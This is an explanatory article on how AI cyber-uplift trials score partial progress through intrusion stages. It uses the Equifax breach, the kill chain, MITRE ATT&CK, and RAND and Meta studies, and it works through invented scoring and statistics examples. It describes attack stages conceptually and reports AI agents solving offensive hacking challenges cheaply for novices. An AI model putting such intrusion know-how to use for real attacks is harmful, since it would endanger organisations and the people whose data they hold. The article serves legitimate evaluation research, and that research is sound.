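# Scoring partial progress through the stages of an intrusion in AI uplift experiments

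## Kill chains, ATT&amp;CK and experiments on AI-assisted hacking

An AI uplift experiment in cybersecurity compares people who attempt a hacking task with help from an AI system against similar people who attempt it without. Uplift is the difference the AI makes to what they achieve. Governments and AI companies want to measure it because a chatbot that can teach a student network security might also help someone break into a company they could not have breached alone. A complete break-in takes many steps, and most volunteers who try one in a laboratory get stuck partway. Researchers therefore also record how far each person got and give partial credit, meaning any score for progress short of the final goal.

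### One intrusion, from the first scan to the stolen records

The 2017 breach of Equifax, an American credit-reporting company, went through most of the stages that researchers now score. *Data Protection* (2018), a report by the US Government Accountability Office (GAO), reconstructs the breach from Equifax's documents and interviews with its officials. GAO did not independently check the company's security controls.

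On 10 March 2017 unidentified people scanned Equifax's systems for a weakness in widely used web software that a federal agency had publicised two days earlier. Equifax had forwarded the warning to its administrators, but the mailing list was out of date and the people who should have installed the fix never received it. The scan found a vulnerable server that ran the website where consumers disputed errors in their credit reports. The intruders got in and confirmed that they could run commands on the server, but took nothing.

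The theft began on 13 May, in what GAO calls a separate incident. The attackers sent queries from the dispute website to other databases and hid them in the network's existing encrypted traffic. One data store held usernames and passwords in plain text, which the attackers used to reach 48 databases unrelated to the website, in addition to the 3 connected to it. They ran about 9,000 queries, some of which returned personal records, and sent the records out in small batches that looked like ordinary web traffic. Equifax had a device for inspecting such traffic, but an expired certificate had stopped it from reading anything encrypted. The intrusion became visible on 29 July, after an administrator renewed the certificate. It had lasted about 76 days and exposed the records of at least 145.5 million people.

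If the score counted only stolen data, the March intruders would get zero, the same as someone whose scan found nothing. Yet they had shown that the system could be breached, which is a good part of the work of an intrusion.

### The kill chain

The habit of dividing an intrusion into stages comes from defenders. Hutchins, Cloppert and Amin (2011), in *Intelligence-Driven Computer Network Defense*, proposed the best-known division while at Lockheed Martin, the American arms manufacturer, and drew on attacks that the company's response team had observed from 2004 to 2010. They took the term "kill chain" from US military doctrine, which breaks the targeting of an enemy into find, fix, track, target, engage and assess. The military speaks of a chain because a failure at any step interrupts the whole process. For intrusions the steps are these:

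1. **Reconnaissance:** the attacker researches possible targets and selects one.
2. **Weaponization:** the attacker combines a means of exploiting a flaw with remote-control software, often inside an ordinary-looking document.
3. **Delivery:** the package reaches the target's systems, typically through an e-mail attachment, a website or a USB stick.
4. **Exploitation:** the attacker's code runs on the victim's machine.
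5. **Installation:** the attacker plants software there that preserves access.
6. **Command and control:** the machine contacts a server that the attacker runs, and the attacker can now work inside the network by hand.
7. **Actions on objectives:** the attacker does what they came to do, which is usually to copy data out, though it may be to damage systems or to move on to other machines.

Hutchins and colleagues wanted to change how defenders thought about intrusions, because incident response at the time started after the compromise. In their model, a defender can stop an attack by blocking any one stage, so they matched each stage with possible countermeasures. For example, patching software blocks exploitation, and an audit log can reveal the final stage.

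Their worked example follows one group through three failed attempts over seven months. In December the defenders blocked delivery and discovered a previously unknown exploit. In March the attackers used the same exploit with new packaging and delivery, and got past the measures that had caught them in December. By June the defenders had protections at every stage from weaponization to command and control. A simple record of outcomes would show three identical failures, but the stage-by-stage record shows that the attackers came much closer to succeeding in March than in June. Stage scores make much the same kind of comparison possible in an uplift experiment, where the interest is in the attacker's progress.

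Because the stages happen in order, a researcher can also infer earlier progress from later progress. Hutchins and colleagues point out that an analyst who detects an intruder at one stage can assume that the earlier stages succeeded. Similarly, a participant who is reading files on an internal server must have found a way in, even if no log recorded how.

The kill chain is too coarse, however, to show experimenters where people got stuck after entry, because six of its seven stages come before the attacker starts on the objective. At Equifax, searching the databases, finding the passwords, spreading to 48 more databases and removing the records would all count as "actions on objectives".

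### ATT&CK

ATT&CK is a public catalogue of attacker behaviour run by MITRE, an American non-profit research organisation. According to MITRE's *Frequently Asked Questions*, the catalogue began in 2013 in a research project on whether data from individual computers could help catch attackers already inside a network. The entries come mainly from public threat intelligence and incident reports, and MITRE revises them twice a year.

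ATT&CK sorts attackers' behaviour by purpose and method. A tactic is the reason for an action, such as obtaining account credentials. A technique is a way of achieving it, such as extracting stored passwords from a machine the attacker already controls. Many techniques divide into sub-techniques, which in this case specify where on the machine the passwords are stored. Procedures, the lowest level, are the particular ways real attackers have carried out a technique.

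The current edition of ATT&CK is version 20, dated 13 October 2026. MITRE's *Updates* (2026) for that release list 15 tactics, 227 techniques and 479 sub-techniques in the part of ATT&CK that covers company networks. The release adds techniques that involve AI and a record of an AI-assisted breach of Mexican government systems. When comparing studies, note that lists of 14 tactics are out of date, because version 19 split "Defense Evasion" into Stealth and Defense Impairment (MITRE's *Updates* for April 2026). MITRE gives the tactics and their goals as follows.

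| Tactic | What the attacker is trying to do |
|---|---|
| Reconnaissance | Gather information for planning |
| Resource Development | Set up resources to support the operation |
| Initial Access | Get into the network |
| Execution | Run malicious code |
| Persistence | Keep the foothold |
| Privilege Escalation | Gain higher-level permissions |
| Stealth | Hide, and pass for normal activity |
| Defense Impairment | Break the tools that defenders rely on |
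| Credential Access | Steal account names and passwords |
| Discovery | Learn what the environment contains |
| Lateral Movement | Move through the environment |
| Collection | Gather the data of interest |
| Command and Control | Communicate with compromised systems |
| Exfiltration | Steal the data |
| Impact | Disrupt, alter or destroy systems and data |

MITRE describes the ATT&CK tactics as unordered, although its table lists them from reconnaissance at the top to theft and damage at the bottom. An attacker's goals change during an operation, and a single intrusion may skip some tactics. In the Equifax breach, the attackers explored, found passwords, used them to reach new databases and then explored again. They were hiding the whole time, so stealth had no particular place in the order. A participant who has performed six tactics has therefore not necessarily got further than one who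 has performed four. Experimenters who want to measure how far participants got have to choose and order the stages themselves. Many borrow from both models, for example by taking "exploitation" from the kill chain and "privilege escalation" and "lateral movement" from ATT&CK.

The kill chain and ATT&CK were first used in defence and are now also used to test AI. In *A Framework for Evaluating Emerging Cyberattack Capabilities of AI*, a Google DeepMind paper, Rodriguez, Popa and colleagues (2025) criticised existing evaluations for testing isolated skills and not systematically covering all the phases of an attack. An uplift study is one of several kinds of test they describe.

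### How an uplift experiment works

Researchers test volunteers on capture-the-flag (CTF) challenges or a cyber range rather than on real companies. In a CTF challenge, a participant proves success by retrieving a hidden string. A cyber range is a simulated network of several machines. One group of participants, the AI arm, has access to an AI system, while the control arm attempts the same tasks without it.

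Researchers assign participants to arms at random. If people could choose, the AI arm might fill up with enthusiasts who were already better with computers, and researchers could not separate their skill from the effect of the AI. Random assignment spreads such differences more evenly in larger samples, but samples tend to be modest. For *RCTs for Frontier AI Governance*, Paskov, Wei and colleagues (2026) interviewed 16 researchers with experience of uplift studies in biology, cybersecurity, education and other fields, and the median study they discussed had 110 participants.

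*Investigating the potential use of frontier AI models for offensive cyberattacks* (Aguirre, van Soest and colleagues, 2026) reports the largest cyber trial discussed here, run at RAND, an American research institute, for the UK government's AI Security Institute. The 157 participants, half of whom had AI tools, attempted three attack chains, each a linked series of tasks. The team also separated novices from technical people, because an average over everybody could hide a large benefit to beginners. The distinction matters for policy too, because helping novices can increase the number of attackers, while helping experts mostly makes existing attackers faster.

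Participants had eight hours, so any completion rate is the share who finished within that time. A time limit is unavoidable, but it means that somebody who would have finished in the ninth hour counts the same as somebody who had no idea where to start.

Researchers should also choose the main outcome before they see the data, especially when they score stages, because each stage adds another possible outcome. Suppose that AI access makes no difference and a team tests five stages separately, each with the usual 5 per cent risk of a false alarm. If the stages were independent, the chance of at least one false alarm would be 1 − 0.95⁵, or about 23 per cent. The real figure is somewhat lower because the same people pass several stages, so the results overlap. But a team that chooses its main stage after seeing the results still has a false-alarm risk above 5 per cent.

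Even carefully designed experiments have several problems. Real criminals do not sign up, so students and professionals stand in for them. People in the control arm can cheat by opening a chatbot on their phones; one researcher interviewed by Paskov and colleagues noted that patients in a drug trial could not get hold of the drug so easily. Participants know whether they have AI, and their expectations may affect how long they persist. The AI product can also change before or during a study. A researcher planning a cyber study told the interviewers that the same model had begun to refuse many more requests than before. Experimenters also need to define "without AI", because some control groups have web search and others have human experts, and uplift is always relative to whatever they have.

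### The floor effect

The most serious difficulty for hacking experiments is that hardly anyone finishes. In RAND's trial, nearly all participants failed the harder attack chains, with or without AI. Statisticians call this a floor effect. When scores cluster at the bottom of the scale, they cannot be used to distinguish the groups.

Suppose a trial has 80 people in each arm, about the size of RAND's, and 1 person in the control arm and 3 in the AI arm complete the whole chain. The completion rate is three times as high in the AI arm, but if AI made no difference, chance would split four finishers at least that unevenly about 62 per cent of the time, by Fisher's exact test, the standard calculation for small counts. Even if nobody in the control arm finished, the AI arm would need 6 finishers for the difference to be statistically significant at the 5 per cent level. If an AI system raised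 the true completion rate from 0 to 3 per cent, a trial this size would usually fail to detect the increase, even though 3 per cent of a large population of would-be attackers is a lot of people.

Suppose that 24 people in the control arm and 44 in the AI arm get through the second stage of the same chain. Chance alone would produce a gap that large less than 1 per cent of the time. With the same participants and the same task, scoring this stage turns an uninformative trial into a fairly clear one. Several of the experts whom Paskov and colleagues interviewed recommended measuring sub-tasks to keep some signal in tasks with many steps.

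The clear result is good evidence that AI helps people pass the second stage. But it is evidence about whole-chain completion, which means passing every stage up to the attacker's final goal, only to the extent that people who pass the second stage go on to pass the others.

### Advice from a chatbot, work by an agent

In the design described so far, a person does the hacking. A chatbot explains, suggests and drafts, but the participant has to judge its answers, carry them out and interpret the results. An agent runs commands, reads the results and chooses the next step itself, and the person may contribute little beyond the goal. A stage score therefore measures how well a person performs with advice when the tool is a chatbot, but mostly measures the software's ability when it is an agent.

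Sperisen, Aguirre and colleagues (2026), in *AI agents put offensive cyber within reach of novices*, ran Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, on the challenges from RAND's trial, using the Sonnet and Opus 4.6 models. The agent solved every challenge in under an hour, for less than 20 dollars in total, and the prompts required no real knowledge of hacking. People using chatbots from August 2025 had almost never solved the harder challenges in eight hours.

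Agents do not necessarily explain the whole gap, because the models were also newer, and the retest compared software with the earlier participants, whereas a randomised trial would have recruited a new control arm. The targets also had no defenders to notice an attack and respond. Still, the result moves the measurement problem to the opposite end of the scale. If two agents solve every challenge, a pass/fail outcome cannot distinguish them, and neither can a stage score, since both have passed every stage.

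The retest also revealed a problem with scoring by stages. One model found a system that a different model had already partly broken into, and it used that progress to save time and money. The kill chain implies that an intruder at a late stage must have passed the earlier ones, but here the previous model had passed them. A score based only on how far the attack had got would have credited the second model with the first one's work.

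## Turning a participant's actions into a stage score

A stage score should record what a participant did, which can differ from how far the attack has progressed. This happens when an AI model continues a break-in that another model began, and it would also happen if a volunteer started on a machine that the previous volunteer had left partly compromised. Researchers can prevent this by giving every participant a fresh copy of the target. They then have to decide what each stage means, what evidence proves that a participant passed it, and how to turn the stages into a number. These decisions can greatly change the measured effect of the AI.

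### Matching stages to ATT&CK tactics

An experiment might have five stages: reconnaissance, exploitation, privilege escalation, lateral movement and exfiltration. For each stage, the table lists the nearest ATT&CK tactics and an example of a checkpoint, an observable event that counts as proof that the participant has passed the stage.

| Stage | Nearest ATT&CK tactics | A possible checkpoint | Where the match is loose |
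|---|---|---|---|
| Reconnaissance | Reconnaissance, or Discovery once inside | The participant names the vulnerable machine and service | The same scan falls under either tactic, depending on where the participant runs it |
| Exploitation | Initial Access, often with Execution | The participant's code runs on the target | ATT&CK has no tactic called exploitation |
| Privilege escalation | Privilege Escalation | The participant gains administrator rights on a machine where they began with fewer | Some ways in give administrator rights at once |
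| Lateral movement | Lateral Movement | The participant works on a second machine, having reached it from the first | Logging in to a database may or may not count |
| Exfiltration | Exfiltration, usually after Collection | A chosen file arrives outside the simulated network | Reading the file is only Collection |

Four of the five stages share a name with a MITRE tactic, but they match the tactics less closely than the names suggest. MITRE's Reconnaissance tactic includes scans that probe the victim's systems directly. Its Discovery tactic, which begins once the attacker is inside the network, also includes scans for vulnerable services. The same scan could therefore fall under either tactic, depending on whether the attacker runs it from outside or inside the network.

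Laboratory networks make this boundary even less clear, since participants often start on a workstation that the organisers have already connected to the target. Whether that workstation counts as "inside" depends on the experimenters' scenario. If a study counts all scanning as reconnaissance, scorers cannot tell when a participant has passed that stage, because attackers scan again each time they reach a new part of the network. A usable checkpoint needs a specific finding, such as the one in the table.

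Attackers use exploitation at several points in an intrusion, so ATT&CK lists it under several tactics. MITRE's *Exploit Public-Facing Application* (2018) belongs to Initial Access. Exploiting a flaw in a service inside the network is a form of lateral movement, and according to MITRE's *Exploitation of Remote Services* it can also give the attacker higher privileges, depending on the service's permissions. A participant who does this has exploited a flaw, moved to another machine and perhaps gained administrator rights in one action, so the experimenters have to decide whether to credit one stage or three.

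Stolen passwords cause the same difficulty without any exploit. MITRE's *Valid Accounts* (2017) describes the use of real account credentials as a way to get in, stay in, gain privileges and evade defences. Many of the recorded cases also involve lateral movement, which is not on that list. In the 2015 attack on Ukraine's electricity network, the attackers used valid accounts to escalate privileges, move between machines and keep their access. A successful login in the logs is therefore weak evidence of any particular stage unless the scorer also knows whose account it was, where the login came from and what the participant could already do.

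MITRE split ATT&CK's Defense Evasion tactic in two in April 2026, but the *Valid Accounts* page, last edited in May, still lists Defense Evasion among the technique's tactics. Two teams could label the same behaviour differently if they worked from different pages or versions, so a study that uses ATT&CK labels should state which version it used.

ATT&CK's tactics have no fixed order, so an experimenter who imposes one needs rules for participants who don't follow it. Looping back is easy to score, since the participant gets credit the first time they pass a stage and keeps it. Skipping is harder to score because, for example, someone who breaks in with administrator rights doesn't need to escalate privileges. Giving them credit for that stage treats them as having shown a skill they never used, but withholding it scores them below someone who took a longer route to the same place. Either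 rule is defensible if the team applies it to both arms, although an AI that is good at finding shortcuts will do better under the rule that gives credit for skipped stages.

### Flags, logs, notes and reviewers

The cleanest evidence is a flag, the hidden string used in capture-the-flag challenges. The participant either submits the right string or does not, and the system records when, without anyone having to interpret the result. But a flag proves only that the participant got hold of the string. If the string is in a file on an internal server, submitting it shows that the participant read the file, but is little evidence of how they got there. Participants who find a flag halfway through also learn that they are on the right track, which a real intruder would not be told. And if organisers place a flag along their intended route, participants who find a different route miss it.

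Logs can record what participants do whichever route they take. The *ReSCIND Performer HSR Dataset Cover Sheet* (2025) gives a good example of what researchers can collect. It comes from IARPA, the research agency of the US intelligence services, whose ReSCIND programme looked for psychological weaknesses in attackers that defenders could exploit. In March and April 2025 the organisers observed 26 people attempting four challenges on small simulated networks. Participants knew the objective but not the intended route, and could choose their own. The organisers kept submitted flags, keystrokes, commands, screen recordings, network traffic, intrusion alerts, system logs and questionnaires, a total of 1.3 terabytes.

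They also used these records to build checkpoint measurements for three of the challenges, such as attempted logins and access to particular servers, and to record progress along alternative paths. Experiments on AI uplift need the same kind of work, because raw logs rarely label actions by stage, such as "lateral movement". The choice of log also matters. For example, IARPA's keystroke files list every key in order but don't include times, so a researcher with only those files could reconstruct a participant's path but not how long any stage took. The command histories do include times.

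Counting logged commands can mislead a comparison between arms, even when the logs are thorough. A participant with an AI may paste in a script that does the work of twenty commands, while a control participant types all twenty and looks busier. Both get the same credit if the scorer instead checks the state of the target, for example whether the participant now has administrator rights.

Participants' own accounts are useful for what logs leave out, such as what someone was trying to do when they got stuck, but they are a poor basis for a score. People forget steps, describe failed attempts as successes and differ in how much they write. The AI could also affect these accounts, because a chatbot may draft fuller notes than the participant would have written about the same progress, or tell a beginner that a failed attempt worked.

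Human reviewers can weigh all of this together, watching a recording alongside the logs to decide whether the participant really passed the stage. However, a reviewer who knows that a participant had AI, and believes that AI helps, may give that participant credit in doubtful cases. Some of the experts interviewed by Paskov and colleagues mentioned a partial remedy, which is to hide which arm a participant was in from whoever assesses the outcome. In a hacking study this means removing chat windows from the recordings, and a reviewer might still recognise AI-written code.

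Two reviewers should score the same recordings independently. When few participants succeed, the reviewers can agree on most recordings and still disagree about many of the successes. Suppose that they watch 100 recordings, that each judges 10 participants to have reached a second machine, and that they agree on 90 recordings. They would agree on about 82 by chance alone, because both say "no" so often. Cohen's kappa, the usual statistic for agreement beyond chance, is (0.90 − 0.82) / (1 − 0.82), or about 0.44 on a scale where 1 is perfect. The reviewers agree on only 5 of the 10 successes that each reports, and accurate scoring matters most for these rare successes at late stages.

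### Counting what red-teamers do

Researchers can also label everything a participant does and count the labels, instead of defining checkpoints. *Risk Psychology & Cyber-Attack Tactics* (Kim, Carney and colleagues, 2025) did this with red-teamers, cybersecurity professionals who attack systems with permission in order to test them. The participants attacked a simulated company network as part of the ReSCIND programme. The study examined whether psychological traits predicted how people attacked and did not test AI assistance, but its data show what such counts look like.

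The experiments ran over two eight-hour days. A language model read the alerts from an intrusion-detection system and sorted them into 11 categories, which the paper calls techniques but which are ATT&CK tactics. It found 1,964 actions by 33 participants, of which 1,399, or 71 per cent, were reconnaissance. The remaining 565 included the other large categories and the rare one that matters most for a completed theft.

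| Label | Actions | Participants |
|---|---|---|
| Reconnaissance | 1,399 | 32 |
| Lateral Movement | 206 | 13 |
| Execution | 175 | 24 |
| Initial Access | 53 | 19 |
| Exfiltration | Few | 3 |

Lateral movement actions were about four times as common as initial access actions, but fewer people performed them. The 13 people who moved laterally did so about 16 times each on average, while the 19 who gained initial access did so about 3 times each. An uplift study that reported "AI users performed more lateral movement" based on action counts could be describing a few very active people, or a tool that tries the same thing repeatedly. The share reaching a stage, meaning the fraction of everyone in an arm who passed it, avoids this problem because it counts each person at most once.

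Counting actions also rewards effort over progress. Kim and colleagues point out that information-gathering goes on throughout an operation, while getting in or changing machines is more of a discrete event. A participant who finds the right server after two scans gets a lower reconnaissance count than one who scans everything for an hour. Participants' division (expert or open) did not significantly predict their counts, which weakens the case for using counts to measure success, although a sample of 33 could miss a moderate difference.

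There is some reason to doubt the labels. Reconnaissance, Lateral Movement, Execution and Initial Access account for 1,833 of the 1,964 actions, which leaves 131 for the other seven categories, including Discovery. That is very little internal exploration for people who spent two days attacking a company network. The language model may have labeled internal scanning as Reconnaissance, or the participants may have explored with commands that the alerts would have missed because they ran on a single machine and sent nothing suspicious across the network.

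There is some evidence that alerts miss part of what attackers do. The same project had earlier labelled the attackers' own notes and found enough mentions of persistence, the tactic of keeping a foothold, to relate them statistically to the attackers' appetite for risk. In the network alerts, persistence appeared for only one participant. The two analyses may not cover the same people, but a network sensor would be likely to miss a stage that takes place quietly on one machine.

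### One invented trial and several scores

The scoring schemes are easiest to compare on a single set of results. In the following invented trial, ten people in the control arm and ten in the AI arm attempt the five stages in order without skipping any. A stage's pass rate is the fraction of people starting it who pass.

| Stage | Control arm: people who passed | AI arm: people who passed | Control arm: pass rate | AI arm: pass rate |
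|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Reconnaissance | 8 | 10 | 8 of 10 (80%) | 10 of 10 (100%) |
| 2. Exploitation | 4 | 7 | 4 of 8 (50%) | 7 of 10 (70%) |
| 3. Privilege escalation | 2 | 3 | 2 of 4 (50%) | 3 of 7 (43%) |
| 4. Lateral movement | 1 | 1 | 1 of 2 (50%) | 1 of 3 (33%) |
| 5. Exfiltration | 0 | 0 | 0 of 1 (0%) | 0 of 1 (0%) |

Whole-chain completion is 0 in both arms. A study that reported only completion would find no uplift.

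The simplest way to give partial credit is to count the stages each person passed. The total is 8 + 4 + 2 + 1 + 0 = 15 for the control arm and 10 + 7 + 3 + 1 + 0 = 21 for the AI arm, a gain of 40 per cent. On average, people passed 1.5 stages without AI and 2.1 with it.

Another scheme scores each person by the furthest stage they reached. Here it gives the same totals, because everyone passed the stages in order. The totals differ when someone skips a stage, so a person who passes stages one, two, four and five scores five by furthest stage but four by number of stages passed.

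Now suppose that the team wants more detail on reconnaissance and splits it into three checkpoints: finding the machine, identifying its software and naming the weakness. Everyone who passed stage one passes all three, and everyone who failed it passes none. The totals become 31 and 41, and the gain falls to 32 per cent, although no participant has done anything differently. The gain falls because reconnaissance now counts three times, and the AI arm's advantage there (10 people against 8, or 25 per cent) is smaller than its advantage at exploitation.

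A team that splits a stage has changed its weight without saying so. Weighted points do this openly by assigning each stage a value. If w₁ to w₅ are the points for the five stages and S₁ to S₅ are the numbers of people who passed them, an arm's total is:

w₁S₁ + w₂S₂ + w₃S₃ + w₄S₄ + w₅S₅

Counting stages is the special case in which every weight is 1. A team that cares mainly about the late stages might choose weights of 0, 0, 20, 30 and 50, so that a complete intrusion earns 100 points. The control arm then scores 2 × 20 + 1 × 30 = 70 and the AI arm scores 3 × 20 + 1 × 30 = 90, so the gain is now 29 per cent.

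| Scheme | Control arm | AI arm | Relative gain | Share of the maximum score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Count of stages | 15 | 21 | +40% | 30% and 42% |
| Stage one split into three checkpoints | 31 | 41 | +32% | 44% and 59% |
| Weights of 0, 0, 20, 30, 50 | 70 | 90 | +29% | 7% and 9% |
| Whole-chain completion | 0 | 0 | None | 0% and 0% |

The three partial-credit schemes give fairly similar relative gains, but as a share of the maximum score, the gain is 12 percentage points under the plain count and 2 under the late-stage weights. Both ways of reporting are correct, but readers need the totals to see that a 29 per cent gain on a very small score is also very small. One extra person passing stage three accounts for the entire 20-point gap in total score under the late-stage weights.

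The measured uplift depends heavily on the weights. The relative gain in a weighted total is an average of the gains at each stage, and a stage counts for more if it has more points and if more people in the control arm passed it. The gains are 25 per cent at stage one, 75 per cent at stage two (exploitation), 50 per cent at stage three and zero at stage four (lateral movement). Exfiltration contributes nothing because nobody passed it. A team that picks the weights after seeing the data could get an uplift of 75 per cent by giving all the points to exploitation, zero by giving them all to lateral movement, or any figure in between.

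Stage weights need a justification from outside the experiment, such as how much time or money real attackers spend on each stage. Equal weights are not neutral either, because they give finding a vulnerable machine the same value as stealing the data.

### Scoring order without assigning points

Ordinal regression avoids weights by treating each person's furthest stage as a rank, so reaching stage three is better than reaching stage two, but not by any fixed amount. In the invented trial, 2 people in the control arm passed no stages, 4 stopped after stage one, 2 after stage two, 1 after stage three and 1 after stage four. In the AI arm the numbers were 0, 3, 4, 2 and 1. In a random pairing of one person from each arm, the AI user would have got further 55 per cent of the time and the control participant 22 per cent, with ties in the other 23 per cent.

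The most common version, the proportional-odds model, puts this in terms of odds. For each stage k it assumes that

log(odds of passing stage k) = aₖ + b × AI

where AI is 1 for people in the AI arm and 0 for the others. The number aₖ captures how hard the stage is to reach for someone without AI, and the single number b captures the effect of AI. Raising e to the power b gives an odds ratio, and a ratio of 1 means that AI makes no difference.

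The odds of passing stage two are 4 to 6 in the control arm and 7 to 3 in the AI arm, a ratio of 3.5. The ratio is infinite at stage one, because everyone in the AI arm passed, about 1.7 at stage three, and 1 at stage four. The model fits a single compromise ratio of roughly 3 to all four stages. With twenty people that estimate is very uncertain, and its 95 per cent interval runs from below 1 to above 10. In a simpler test that compares the ranks in the two arms, chance alone would produce a gap this large about one time in five.

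Splitting reconnaissance into three checkpoints doesn't change the estimate from an ordinal regression, because nobody stopped between the new checkpoints and the ranking stays the same. But the model assumes that AI multiplies the odds of getting beyond each stage by the same amount. This is often in doubt in an uplift study, since a chatbot may be much better at explaining a known flaw than at helping someone find their way around an unfamiliar network. An ordinal model can estimate whether people with AI tended to get further overall, but finding out where the AI helped still requires looking at the stages one by one.

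### Why the AI arm's pass rate can fall

In the invented trial, the AI arm has a lower pass rate than the control arm at stage three (43 per cent against 50) and stage four (33 per cent against 50). Yet more people passed stage three in the AI arm (3 against 2), and 1 person in each arm passed stage four.

The pass rates have different denominators, because only 4 people in the control arm started stage three, compared with 7 in the AI arm. If the arms are otherwise alike, about 4 of those 7 would have reached stage three without help, and the other 3 got through exploitation because of the AI. Suppose the AI has no effect on stage three. The 4 stronger people pass at the control arm's rate, so 2 of them succeed. The other 3 are weaker on average, and 1 succeeds, so the pass rate is 3 of 7. At stage four, 1 of the 2 stronger people passes and the weaker person fails, so the pass rate is 1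 of 3. The AI arm's pass rate is lower than the control arm's at both stages, even though the AI made no one perform worse.

Other explanations fit the same numbers. The AI might have helped the stronger people at stage three, so that 3 of the 4 passed while all the newcomers failed. Or it might have misled the stronger people, so that only 1 of the 4 passed but 2 of the 3 newcomers did. We can't tell from the counts which is true, because the experimenters randomly assigned people to arms at the start of the trial, not at the start of stage three. By stage three the two groups differ in skill, and the AI caused that difference.

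For this reason the share of participants reaching a stage is the safer comparison. It counts all ten people in each arm, including those who dropped out early, and so preserves the random assignment. Its drawback is that it includes gains from earlier stages. The AI arm's lead at stage three, 30 per cent against 20, may come entirely from help at stage two. To measure the AI's effect on privilege escalation alone, a team has to start everyone at that stage, on a machine they already control, and randomly assign the AI there.

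Time per stage has the same problem. It is the interval between passing one checkpoint and passing the next, and researchers like it because it can reveal help even when everyone succeeds. Suppose that the 4 control participants who pass exploitation take 60 minutes each. In the AI arm, 4 similar participants take 45 minutes each, and 3 others who would have failed without AI take 150 minutes each. The average time in the AI arm is then 90 minutes, which is 30 minutes longer than in the control arm, even though the AI sped up everyone who could already do the task and enabled others to do it.

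A better method is to start the clock for everyone at the beginning of the trial and compare the share who have passed the stage by each hour. People who never pass stay in the calculation as "not yet". Statisticians call such observations censored, and the methods for handling them come from medical trials, in which some patients are still alive when the study ends. In the invented trial, the control arm correctly has no median time for exploitation, because fewer than half its members passed that stage.

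### What to fix before the trial

These choices are harder to make honestly after the data arrive than before. In the invented trial, a team that wanted a dramatic finding would report the 75 per cent gain in exploitation, and a team that wanted to reassure people would report completion. Researchers guard against this by publishing a dated plan before the trial begins, which is called pre-registration.

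The plan should define the checkpoints in enough detail that a stranger could score a recording from them. It should specify what evidence counts for each checkpoint, how to treat shortcuts and what to do about missing records. Missing records can matter more than they seem to. Kim and colleagues excluded another 31 participants because of incomplete data, almost as many as they analysed. If records go missing more often in one arm, say because the AI tool crashes the recording software, comparing the remaining participants is no longer fair. A small pilot can help the team avoid stages that everyone passes or no one does, both of which occur in the AI arm of the invented trial.

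If the team uses weights, it should list them in the plan and explain where they come from. If it publishes the number of people who passed each stage along with the score, readers can try other weights.

The plan also needs one main outcome. Completion is the natural choice when a fair number of participants are likely to finish, because a completed intrusion is what people worry about. When hardly anyone is likely to finish, the team could use the furthest stage each participant reaches, analysed by ordinal regression, or the share of participants who reach a particular stage that matters for the threat in question. A scoring rule cannot establish whether progress at that stage predicts a completed intrusion. The plan should also say whether the team will report relative gains or percentage points.

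If the team also wants to test the stages separately, it needs to correct for the number of tests. Suppose that five stages, in order, give these invented p-values, where a p-value is the probability of a gap at least as large if AI made no difference: 0.03, 0.008, 0.012, 0.20 and 1. Without correction, the first three would pass the usual 5 per cent threshold. There are several ways to be stricter:

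- The Bonferroni correction divides the threshold by the number of tests, so each p-value has to be no more than 0.01. Only stage two qualifies.
- Holm's method starts with the smallest p-value and relaxes the threshold as it goes, from 0.05/5 to 0.05/4 and so on, stopping at the first failure. Stages two and three qualify, since 0.008 is below 0.01 and 0.012 is below 0.0125. Stage one fails, since 0.03 is above 0.0167.
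- Fixed-sequence testing uses the full 5 per cent threshold for each stage but takes the stages in an order chosen beforehand, and stops at the first failure. Going from the first stage to the last, stages one, two and three qualify. Going backwards from exfiltration, the procedure stops at once and the team can claim nothing.

Each method keeps the risk of one or more false positives across the five tests at 5 per cent or less, so a team can use any of them if it chooses before seeing the p-values. Holm's method is never less powerful than Bonferroni's. Fixed-sequence testing suits a kill chain, where the early stages have the most data, if the team accepts learning little about the late ones.

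Kim and colleagues instead ran one overall test for each of their four psychological scales, and all four were significant. They treated the follow-up results for particular tactics as exploratory. That was sensible, because four scales and 11 tactics make 44 possible effects, and about 2 of the 12 they found at the 5 per cent threshold would be expected by chance even if none of the 44 were real.

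Even so, correcting for multiple testing does not help if the tests themselves understate the uncertainty. Kim and colleagues used a Poisson model, which assumes that the variance of the counts equals their mean, but the variance in their data was about 3.64 times what the model allows. Ignoring this extra variation usually makes the margins of error too small and the tests less conservative, although Kim and colleagues describe the effect as more conservative. A rough adjustment multiplies the margins by the square root of 3.64, or about 1.9. With that adjustment, none of the 12 individual effects reaches the 5 per cent threshold, while two of the four overall tests do. Uplift studies that count actions will probably have the same problem, because one scan can set off dozens of alerts. The analysis plan should name a model that allows for the extra variation, or use checkpoints that each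 person passes only once.

One expert interviewed by Paskov and colleagues suggested also registering expectations about the real world. Before the trial, the team would ask specialists how good a proxy the tasks are and write down what the results would imply. The same expert pointed out that a study has to restrict people to particular routes, so finding no uplift on one route does not rule it out on others. For the invented trial, the team might have written that two more people in ten getting through exploitation would justify a larger study, and that no change in completion would not justify calling the AI safe. Both statements would be much easier to doubt if the team had written them after seeing the results.

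## Meta's 2024 study: four checkpoints on one machine

In July 2024 Meta published a hacking experiment alongside its Llama 3 models. *CYBERSECEVAL 3* (Wan, Nikolaidis et al., 2024) tested whether a chatbot running Llama 3 405B, the largest of those models, helped people break into a computer faster, or get further, than they could with a search engine alone. That model is now outdated. The volunteers in RAND's trial, which began about a year later, had models as recent as GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1, and agents have since solved RAND's challenges with almost no human skill involved. But Meta's team published its criteria for passing each stage and a long list of its own doubts, so readers can check how it scored the stages and what conclusions the scores can support.

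### Two hours, two machines

Meta recruited through its internal interest groups. Of the 141 employees who volunteered, 97 were eligible because they worked full time, knew how to use a Linux terminal and lived in a country where Meta had approved the research. Meta scheduled 85 of them, and 62 finished both halves of a session. Wan and colleagues do not say how many of the other 23 never turned up and how many left partway. If some left because they were making no progress, the 62 who finished were, on average, slightly better at hacking than the 85 who were scheduled.

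Meta classified the 62 participants by self-reported experience. The 31 experts had backgrounds such as professional penetration testing (breaking into systems with the owner's permission), hacking competitions and practical certifications. The other 31 counted as novices, whatever their job. This was a fairly broad definition of "novice", since all of them worked at a large technology company and were already comfortable using the Linux command line.

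Each session lasted two and a half hours, with proctors on a video call. Participants spent the first hour attacking one target with a search engine and no AI. After a break of five to ten minutes, they spent the second hour attacking a different target with a search engine and the model. The goal each time was to run commands as "root", the Linux account with full control of the machine.

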